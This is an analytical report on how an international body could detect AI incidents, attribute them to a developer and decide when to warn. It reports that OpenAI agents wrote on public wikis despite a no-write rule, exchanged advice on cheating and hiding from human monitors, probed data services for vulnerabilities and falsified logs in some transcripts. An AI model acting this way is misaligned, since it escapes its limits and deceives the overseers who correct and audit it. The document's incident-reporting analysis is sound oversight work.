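National authorities can often get those documents, but each can act only for its own country. In December 2025, the chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people. Several countries reacted within days of the scandal becoming public, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator opened an investigation.

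Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses borders. Its list includes the EU but not Chile or Kenya, so the exchange might cover only the Portuguese patients. A useful network would have to include countries that use AI systems but don't build the leading ones.

### Why companies rarely share incidents

Developers could fill many of these gaps themselves. When Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, he hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he acknowledges that this has largely not happened and attributes this to liability.

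Someone who sues a company must show that it caused harm, and the company may have to hand over its incident reports, which are written records of harm. Detailed, honest reports are more useful to engineers, but also to the lawyers suing the company. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

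Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as records of harm without using that word. McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers help turn its incidents into new engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase its liability. This could make products safer, but an international body would learn nothing from it. Liability can also push a company towards openness, since a court may punish it more severely for hiding a danger it knew about, but this threat is weaker if the company expects nobody to find out.

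Governments have shared information about computer security flaws for decades, because companies benefit from it too. They have avoided collecting evidence of AI harm because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, which makes it politically harder. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the system later. Under that plan, an official database would include break-ins by AI agents years before it included harms such as wrong medication doses.

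### The German wiki

DSEWiki is a German-language website about programming that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, AI agents began to use it as a message board.

OpenAI had given the agents research questions to answer within a time limit. They could read the web but were not supposed to write on it. They found a way to do so and left each other answers, along with advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates up to its publication.

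| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and make backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on a different topic |
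| 4 September | Independent researchers and Reuters publish their findings |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The moderator saw the posts nine days after they began but treated them as spam. In terms of the funnel, somebody had detected the activity, but the case went no further until someone outside OpenAI publicly recognised it as the work of escaped AI agents three months later.

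Four members of a group called the Nightingale Collective recognised it: Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the attack on Hugging Face, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open web. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included old wikis. They found the posts on DSEWiki and used the site's public edit history to reconstruct pages that the moderator had deleted.

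The researchers reported about 18,000 posts, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Other outlets gave 15,000 to 17,000 for DSEWiki alone, perhaps because they counted different things. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reported that the agents had given themselves 3,700 different names. The researchers published their data so that others could check it.

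Several pieces of evidence linked the agents on the German wiki to OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence, because anyone can choose such a name. Stronger evidence was that visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and the agents' activity then stopped abruptly. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's.

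Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Some of the company's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. If the researchers are right about the visits, someone at OpenAI may have known in June, more than ten weeks before publication, and may not have told the company's leaders.

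OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It said its disclosure practices "need to expand" but did not say when it had learned of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

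No US law required OpenAI to tell the public about the wiki incident. The company has signed the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident doesn't clearly fit either category. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it had received it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

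News monitoring picked up the incident last. The entry in the OECD's news monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), is dated 4 September, almost fifteen weeks after the agents first posted on DSEWiki. Its AI-written summary places the events in spring 2024, two years too early.

### The search for more sites

Once the researchers had published their data, others could look for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, told his own AI agent to search the web for the odd names and phrases those agents had used. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers. The group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

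These finds are weaker evidence than the original report. Most consist of a few posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company. Anyone who had read the report could have imitated the agents' style, so a body should look for server records showing that a post predates 4 September.

Sometimes a third party had recorded the agents' activity without knowing it. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, linked some of the activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. According to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), the statistics page showed that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they also wrote their queries for US crime data into the university's public log.

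Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found earlier activity from March, two months before the first posts on DSEWiki. Agents with ordinary data-gathering tasks had searched public data services for vulnerabilities when they couldn't get the data normally, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a framework for reporting such incidents. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on its models' misbehaviour. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard about it.

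OpenAI's framework sets a target of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. Outsiders could therefore wait longest for news of the incidents that affect them most. The framework is voluntary, but it lets an international body ask specifically whether OpenAI has opened a case and on which track.

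### Counting Grok's images

The Grok scandal was much easier to measure from outside. Users of X posted requests for Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the resulting images as replies. Outsiders therefore knew which system had made the images and could count them without help from xAI, Grok's developer.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January 2026. She estimated that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, a figure that TIME also reported.

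The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covered a longer period, from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that time. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which gives a total of about 3 million. About 100 of the sampled images were sexualised and appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 across all 4.6 million.

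The larger estimate, a 65% share, comes from a sample of 20,000, so its random error is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images. Allowing for random error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The choice of what to count made a bigger difference. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center used a broader definition of sexualised images and an AI tool to find them. It didn't examine the users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people and of people who may have consented. That total works out at roughly 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's 6,700, though the two studies covered different periods.

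The differences between the three estimates hardly matter for a warning. Even by the lowest estimate, Grok was producing sexualised images on an enormous scale, and an international body could have published that estimate with a description of the method. None of the three covered images that people had made privately in Grok's separate app.

### What stays invisible

Most conversations with AI assistants are private, and only the developer can search them on a large scale. OpenAI has used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour might have caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations with such a change. Even OpenAI could search only the conversations of users whose settings allowed it. An outside body would have to ask users to donate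 their conversations, and those who agree may not be typical of all users.

Agents that a company uses internally are even harder to observe. If the agents on DSEWiki had exchanged the same messages on OpenAI's own servers, the researchers would have had no edit history to find. Outsiders read the Hugging Face attackers' messages only because OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

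People outside seldom learn of near misses. When a pharmacist catches a wrong dose in time, the hospital has no injury to record. Aviation collects near misses because, as McGregor notes, people who report failures know that the system exists to prevent further failures, not to punish them. An international body could offer pharmacists and software maintainers a similar confidential reporting channel without asking developers for anything.

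Other harms leave no public trace because the victims never learn that AI was involved. For example, an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system usually gets the same email as any other rejected applicant.

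## Naming a source without the developer's logs

Once outsiders have noticed that something went wrong, an international body still has to work out the cause. This involves four separate claims: that an event happened, that an AI system caused it, that the system belonged to a particular developer, and that a particular flaw made the system behave as it did. The body can be certain of one claim and have almost no evidence for the next. For example, hospital files can establish that the thirty patients bled, and screenshots may tie the dose to one assistant, but neither shows why the assistant got the dose wrong.

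Harm happens to people and computers outside the company, and hospitals and website owners keep their own records of it. Those records contain only indirect traces of an agent's owner, such as an internet address, and usually no trace of why the agent acted as it did. Outsiders can sometimes find a cause by experiment, but only while they can still use the same version of the system.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it did. They say the evidence supports a cause only where it favours that explanation over its rivals. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean that its written reasoning contained the idea, not that the agent has a mind. Both practices would be useful for an international body to adopt.

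### The requests to a UN statistics site

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) runs a public statistics site, UNCTADstat. Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, the site received more than 16,000 automated requests for economic data through a public website-scanning service. The service's reports stayed publicly available online.

Rowan Howard-Jones, an engineer and independent researcher, went through these records after reading an earlier report by Transluce. In a blog post on 26 September, Howard-Jones concluded that OpenAI was "highly likely" to have run the agents behind the requests, according to *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026).

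The agents' labels, such as "CHATGPTTEST1", were part of the evidence, but anyone could have typed them. The internet addresses were stronger evidence. Howard-Jones found 54 addresses in Microsoft's cloud that someone had used for edits and searches about UNCTAD on FractalWiki, a small public wiki. Of these, 45 had also been used to edit DSEWiki, the German wiki, where OpenAI had already confirmed its role.

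This evidence is good but indirect. The addresses connect OpenAI to people or programs that were interested in UNCTAD's data, but not directly to the requests, which reached UNCTAD from the scanning service. Connecting OpenAI to the requests requires assuming that the agents on the wiki and the agents using the scanner were the same, or at least worked together. Cloud companies also reassign addresses between customers, so an investigator would want to compare the dates.

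Howard-Jones told UNCTAD's security team about a weakness in the site before publishing. OpenAI also contacted the UN, but it is unclear whether before or after the blog post. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. She did not say that the agents were OpenAI's. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* took her statement to imply "some form of ownership" but noted that OpenAI's role remained unconfirmed.

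According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), UNCTAD had disclosed by 28 September that OpenAI had notified it about a "rogue AI model" that targeted its statistics site. UNCTAD said the model had targeted the site more than 16,000 times but had not compromised confidential information or disrupted the service. It called for mandatory reporting of such incidents. Melissa Fleming, a UN under-secretary-general, said the UN was "also the victim of a rogue AI model".

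If OpenAI told UNCTAD that its own model was responsible, it privately confirmed something it had not confirmed to the press. But the notice may only have repeated the researcher's findings and offered to discuss them. UNCTAD's figure also matches Howard-Jones's, so it may have come from the blog post rather than UNCTAD's own count. UNCTAD's server records could show how many requests arrived, but probably not who sent them, because the requests came through the scanning service.

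OpenAI also told TechCrunch that it had found an overlap between some of the activity outsiders had described and cases it had already investigated, according to Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*. The overlap may or may not include the UNCTAD activity.

| Claim | Evidence by the end of September 2026 | How strong it was |
|---|---|---|
| The site received thousands of automated requests | Public scan reports; UNCTAD's statement | Very strong |
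| AI agents sent them | Labels; the way the sender kept changing its approach after failures; UNCTAD's mention of an AI model | Strong |
| OpenAI ran the agents | Labels; addresses that had also edited DSEWiki; UNCTAD's account of OpenAI's notice | Fairly strong, but without OpenAI's public confirmation |
| A particular flaw made them persist | Guesses about what task they had | Weak |

Howard-Jones could not find out what instructions the agents had. The agents may have been collecting data, or OpenAI may have been testing how well they could find public figures. Without the instructions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents ignored a limit or were never given one.

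Under a reporting duty, UNCTAD could have learned about the requests long before the blog post, which came 14 weeks after the requests stopped. The duty would have to cover minor incidents, though, because a law limited to serious harm would probably have missed this case. The figures were public, Howard-Jones did not call the activity hacking, and OpenAI classes "excessive numbers of queries to sites" as lower-risk.

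### How weak clues add up

Howard-Jones's labels and addresses are weak evidence separately but stronger together. Likelihood ratios are one way to work out how much stronger. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a suspicion is right than if it is wrong.

Suppose an international body suspects that one company's agents have filled a website with strange posts. The company runs about a fifth of all such agents, so the body starts with odds of 1 to 4. It then finds three clues:

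- The accounts have names that refer to the company. The body estimates that 60% of groups of the company's agents would choose such names, but only 20% of other groups, including pranksters. The ratio is 3.
- The posts come from a cloud service that the company uses. Many others use it too, so the ratio is only 2.
- Someone visited the site from the company's own addresses just before the posts stopped. The body thinks this is 10 times more probable if the agents belonged to the company.

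It multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds that the company ran the agents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Names | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Cloud addresses | 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Visits | 10 | 15 to 1 | 94% |

Multiplying the ratios works only if each clue adds new information. A forger who wanted to frame the company could choose the names and also rent servers from the right cloud service. If the body considers this realistic, it might count the names and addresses as a single clue with a ratio of 3. The same evidence then gives odds of 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and the chance of accusing the wrong company nearly doubles, from 6% to 12%.

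The visits matter most, so the body should check most carefully whether the addresses belong to the company and whether other companies' staff also visited that day. If the ratio for the visits were 3 instead of 10, the probability would fall from 88% to 69%. The probability also depends on the starting odds. For a company that runs only one in 20 such agents, the same clues would give a probability of 61%.

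All these ratios are guesses, and two sensible analysts could easily disagree by a factor of two, but they would see which clue they disagreed about. The body could have them write down their estimates separately before comparing them.

A warning should also define the words it uses for probability. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for at least 90%. A reader who doesn't know the scale may take either phrase to mean "certain".

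### How a UN inquiry worked without entry

Whether 88% is enough to name a company depends on how much harm a mistaken publication would do and on the standard of proof, which is how sure a body must be before it states something as a finding. UN human rights inquiries often have to choose a standard for cases in which a government denies them access.

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry on North Korea under Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge. North Korea rejected the inquiry and never let the commission into the country. The commission instead held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. It interviewed more than 240 other people in confidence, because many feared for relatives still in North Korea.

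The commission's standard was "reasonable grounds". It required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened. A criminal conviction requires considerably more. Lawyers don't attach a percentage to reasonable grounds, and some rank it below "more likely than not".

North Korea denied having political prison camps. Former prisoners and guards described them, and satellite images showed camps still in operation. The testimony and the images supported each other well because they were unlikely to share a mistake. A witness may exaggerate or misremember, but that would not change what a satellite image shows. In its report of February 2014, the UN commission of inquiry concluded that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity.

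The commission's findings about the camps were still well supported after one witness proved unreliable. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known survivor of the camps, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong, and North Korea used this to attack the whole report. But Shin was one of more than 300 people who had spoken to the commission, and its findings did not depend on his account. If an AI warning relied on one leaked screenshot, discrediting the screenshot would leave the warning without evidence.

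The commission's evidence was weaker in other respects. Most people who escape North Korea come from provinces near the Chinese border, so it heard less about the rest of the country. Testimony from many witnesses is also better at establishing a pattern than at proving who gave a particular order. Similarly, patients in three countries could provide reasonable grounds to believe that an assistant was recommending dangerous doses, but not that a particular update had caused it.

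A body could therefore state its confidence in each claim separately. It could say that it is certain thirty patients bled, that it has reasonable grounds to believe the assistant recommended the dose, and that it does not know why.

### When silence counts against a party

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not search Albania's files to learn what Albania had known about the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a victim in this position may rely more freely on indirect evidence, because the state that controls the territory usually also controls the proof. The indirect evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

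The Court found such evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and experts who visited the coast established that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines. Although the Court never established who had laid the mines, it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

Britain withheld evidence too, refusing the Court's request for the naval orders behind the ships' voyage on grounds of naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. So the judges gave an outsider more freedom to use indirect evidence, but they did not treat a refusal as a substitute for that evidence.

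The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter with governments that don't cooperate. In cases about people who had disappeared in Chechnya, Russia repeatedly refused to hand over its investigation files, and the court counted the refusals against Russia. But the relatives first had to present some evidence, such as testimony from neighbours who had seen soldiers take the person away. Russia had a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to help the court establish the facts, whereas a developer usually has no such duty towards an international body.

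A developer's silence is most informative when the body has asked a precise question that the developer could easily answer and an innocent company would have strong reason to answer. It is less informative if the developer must protect users' privacy, is defending a lawsuit or is still searching its records, and lawyers often advise even innocent companies to say nothing.

In the example of the strange posts, suppose that 60% of responsible companies would ignore the body's letter, as would 40% of companies that had nothing to do with the posts. Silence is then 1.5 times as likely from a responsible company, and it raises the probability that the company is responsible only from 88% to 92%. Now suppose that the law requires an answer, and that only 6% of innocent companies would break it. If 60% of responsible companies still stayed silent, silence would be 10 times as likely from a responsible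 company, and the probability would rise to 99%. A legal duty to reply would therefore make silence stronger evidence of responsibility, even if responsible companies ignored the duty as often as they ignored the letter.

The body still can't identify a specific fault from the developer's silence. Suppose it thinks there's a 50% chance that the wrong dose came from a faulty drug table, 30% that it came from a false web page and 20% that the assistant miscalculated. If the developer would keep quiet about any of these, its silence doesn't change those chances. The silence may make it more likely that the assistant was at fault, but not that the drug table was.

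### What the press made of a UN report

Newspapers can overstate a body's claims even when the body words them carefully. In March 2021, the UN experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya published a report describing fighting there a year earlier. They wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. They listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target, among the weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. They added that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

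In late May, *New Scientist* reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets reported as fact that a killer robot had hunted down a human without orders.

The UN experts described what the Kargu-2 could do, but they did not state that one had chosen its own target in that battle or that one had killed anybody. A soldier can also steer such a drone by remote control. Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which is what matters for an arms embargo, but to learn who or what had selected the target, the experts would have needed the drone's settings or the operators' records. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

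The UN experts were partly to blame for the confusion. They described a weapon's abilities alongside an account of an attack without explaining whether anyone had used those abilities. A sentence saying that they had no evidence of which mode the operators had used would have made the headlines much less likely.

The UNCTAD case raised a milder form of the same problem. TechRadar's headline included "allegedly", while Fakti's presented OpenAI's role as a fact. An AI warning should therefore include a short list of what the issuing body has not established, near the top, where a journalist in a hurry will see it.

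### What access adds

METR and Redwood Research learned far more about the attack on Hugging Face than they could have from outside, but OpenAI set most of the terms.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July 2026 or later. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims.

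OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, although it had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running AI models and used roughly $400,000 worth. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. An international body with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite it back.

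The investigators were originally due to make a single two-day visit at the end of July, but they returned in early August because they had questions about how OpenAI had put its data together. In their second report, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts for a third visit in mid-August. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied the fuller data.

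The extra visits also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a joint project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had ended the visits after the first two days, the investigators might have published that error in good faith. A body that receives a batch of logs should first ask how the developer selected them and what it left out.

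Even with the fuller data, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, because there were about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. According to MINT Research, the agents ran on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. An international body that uses AI agents this way should have people check the most important passages.

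In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents also falsified the logs, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale cases of this. Still, investigators can't assume that a developer's log accurately records what an agent did, even if the developer is honest. Records from the victim's computers remain useful as a check.

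OpenAI let the investigators see material that it could have kept to itself. Other developers may have worse incidents without inviting investigators in. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that their collection of incidents depends on what companies chose to disclose, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. An international body that publishes a list of incidents by developer would face the same problem, because the companies at the top might be the ones that had disclosed the most.

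## When to publish and how to treat the developer fairly

An international body may be 88% sure which company's AI system caused some harm and still not know whether to publish a warning. The decision depends on what people could do with the warning, how much damage a mistaken one would cause, and how soon better evidence might arrive. The body must also decide how much to tell the developer beforehand and how long to wait for a reply.

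Governments already use written criteria to decide which disease outbreaks to report internationally, and researchers have proposed similar criteria for AI incidents. These criteria don't cover public warnings, but they can help a body choose which cases to pursue.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations is a flowchart for governments that have detected a possible health emergency. It asks four questions:

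- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify the WHO. It must report smallpox, polio from wild viruses, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza without going through them.

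The WHO's examples make it easy to answer yes. An impact can be serious "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified", and enquiries from the international media count towards a yes on the fourth question. By analogy, the thirty patients with internal bleeding would qualify. An AI assistant is an unusual source of an overdose, and there are similar cases in three countries.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new virus or of drug-resistant bacteria. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international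 concern, but also 80 of the other 129, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms. The investigator and the experts agreed least on the vaguer questions. They agreed about seriousness only half the time, but about travel and trade restrictions 96% of the time.

Edelstein and colleagues considered this acceptable. Missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than checking a harmless one, and governments sent the WHO few notifications. The WHO's staff can look into a false alarm without frightening anyone. An AI body could use an equally loose test to decide when to open a case or write to a developer, but it would need a stricter test for issuing public warnings.

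### Eight criteria for AI incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. The three possible results are "escalate", which triggers an international response, "alert", which means sharing information or offering help, and "discard", which means no international action.

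| Criterion | Question | Result if yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue (if no, discard) |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue (if no, discard) |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Add up the harm from related incidents |
| 5 | Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Does spread across borders call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
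| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a fault that other systems may share? | Alert |

The first two criteria are filters. The first removes an incident only if investigators are fairly confident that AI played no part, so doubtful cases stay in while investigators look for more evidence. The second can exclude fields of use. Gomez and colleagues propose excluding none, but in their tests they discarded a military case because of a military exclusion. A body such as the UN's scientific panel, which may assess only non-military AI, would need that exclusion anyway.

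The third criterion covers dangers for which nobody should wait for proof of harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a model that could greatly help criminals, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.

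In such cases the developer may see the danger begin but not the harm that follows, perhaps in another country. By the time anyone has confirmed the harm, it may be too late to prevent more. As worded, the last two triggers apply until someone confirms that the danger is under control, which helps when the developer stays silent. But outsiders would first have to find out about the theft or the loss of control, and often only the developer knows.

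Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and an effort to plant Russian propaganda in AI training data. Two led to alerts: a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed, and an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

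They discarded the other three. One was the military case, about Israeli targeting systems, and another was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The third was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent conversations beforehand but had not alerted the authorities. The chatbot could have helped detect the danger but had not caused it, so the case did not meet the first criterion. A public body might still want to discuss such a case, though not as a warning about a harmful product.

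The severity scale was poor at measuring psychological harm and harm to dignity. The paper gives two accounts of the Grok case. In one passage, the combined harm from the images reached the severity threshold. In another, neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4, and both were escalated only because they crossed borders. Either way, a body shouldn't dismiss a case just because it scores low on a scale built around deaths, injuries and financial losses.

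The fourth criterion, which covers patterns, is the hardest to apply without shared data. Investigators link incidents that have a common cause and happen close together in time. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for similar behaviour by different models. A developer can reliably make only the first kind of link from its own records. Investigators need data from several developers to detect a fault shared by several companies' models, a rise in incidents across the industry, a geographical cluster or an operation that uses several providers.

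Even that may not be enough, because three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the links, in some cases months or years later, when the time windows would have closed.

An outside body lacks each developer's records, but it can hear from hospitals and users in many countries, whichever product they use. If it accepted AI as a likely cause, it would escalate the case of the thirty patients under the sixth criterion without any logs, because harm is confirmed in more than one country.

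The sixth criterion can also trigger a permanent warning. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm crosses borders every week, and people would soon ignore a constant warning about it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue for agreeing on a normal rate and reacting when the rate rises, much as banks do with fraud. But developers hold the figures, and calling a rate "normal" can make a serious harm seem acceptable.

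### Weighing a warning against a false alarm

Not every case that deserves international attention calls for a public warning. To decide whether to issue one, the body can compare the good a warning would do if the danger is real with the harm it would cause if there is no danger.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that a warning would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is *p* × *B*. The probability that there is no danger is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The body should warn if

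*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

*B* and *C* must be in the same unit, which in the dosing case could be one serious bleed or an equally bad injury. A false alarm could injure people too, because frightened patients might stop taking their blood thinner and suffer a stroke.

Suppose the body thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant is giving dangerous doses. If it is, a warning would prevent 40 bleeds. If it isn't, the false alarm would do as much harm as 10 bleeds. The expected benefit of warning now is 0.3 × 40 = 12 bleeds prevented and the expected harm is equivalent to 0.7 × 10 = 7 bleeds, so the net benefit is equivalent to preventing 5 bleeds. With these values of *B* and *C*, the body should prefer warning to staying silent at any probability above 20%.

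The body could also wait a week for better evidence. If the danger is real, more patients will bleed in the meantime, and the later warning will prevent only 28 bleeds. But if the week is certain to settle the facts, the body will not issue a false alarm. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, which is higher than that of warning now.

Now suppose the developer withholds its records, so the body has only a one-in-five chance of settling the question within the week. Otherwise, it ends the week as unsure as before, and a warning is then worth only 0.3 × 28 − 0.7 × 10 = 1.4.

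| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Warn now | 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 | 5 |
| Wait a week, certain to learn the facts | 0.3 × 28 | 8.4 |
| Wait a week, one chance in five of learning them | 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 1.4 | 2.8 |

Warning now is therefore better if the developer won't cooperate. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of learning the facts within the week is above about 51%.

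The probability that the assistant is dangerous stays at 30% throughout, so the body has not treated the developer's silence as a sign of guilt. It has only recognised that there is less to gain from waiting, which seems to me the fairest reason for acting faster against a developer that doesn't cooperate. This reasoning also gives the developer a way to gain time, for example by promising to supply the relevant logs by Thursday.

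The body can also issue a milder alert that doesn't name the product. Suppose this alert would prevent only 25 bleeds, but a false alarm would do only as much harm as 2 bleeds. Issuing it now has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 25 − 0.7 × 2 = 6.1 bleeds prevented, which is more than naming the assistant now. The body could publish the milder alert immediately and name the product when it has better evidence.

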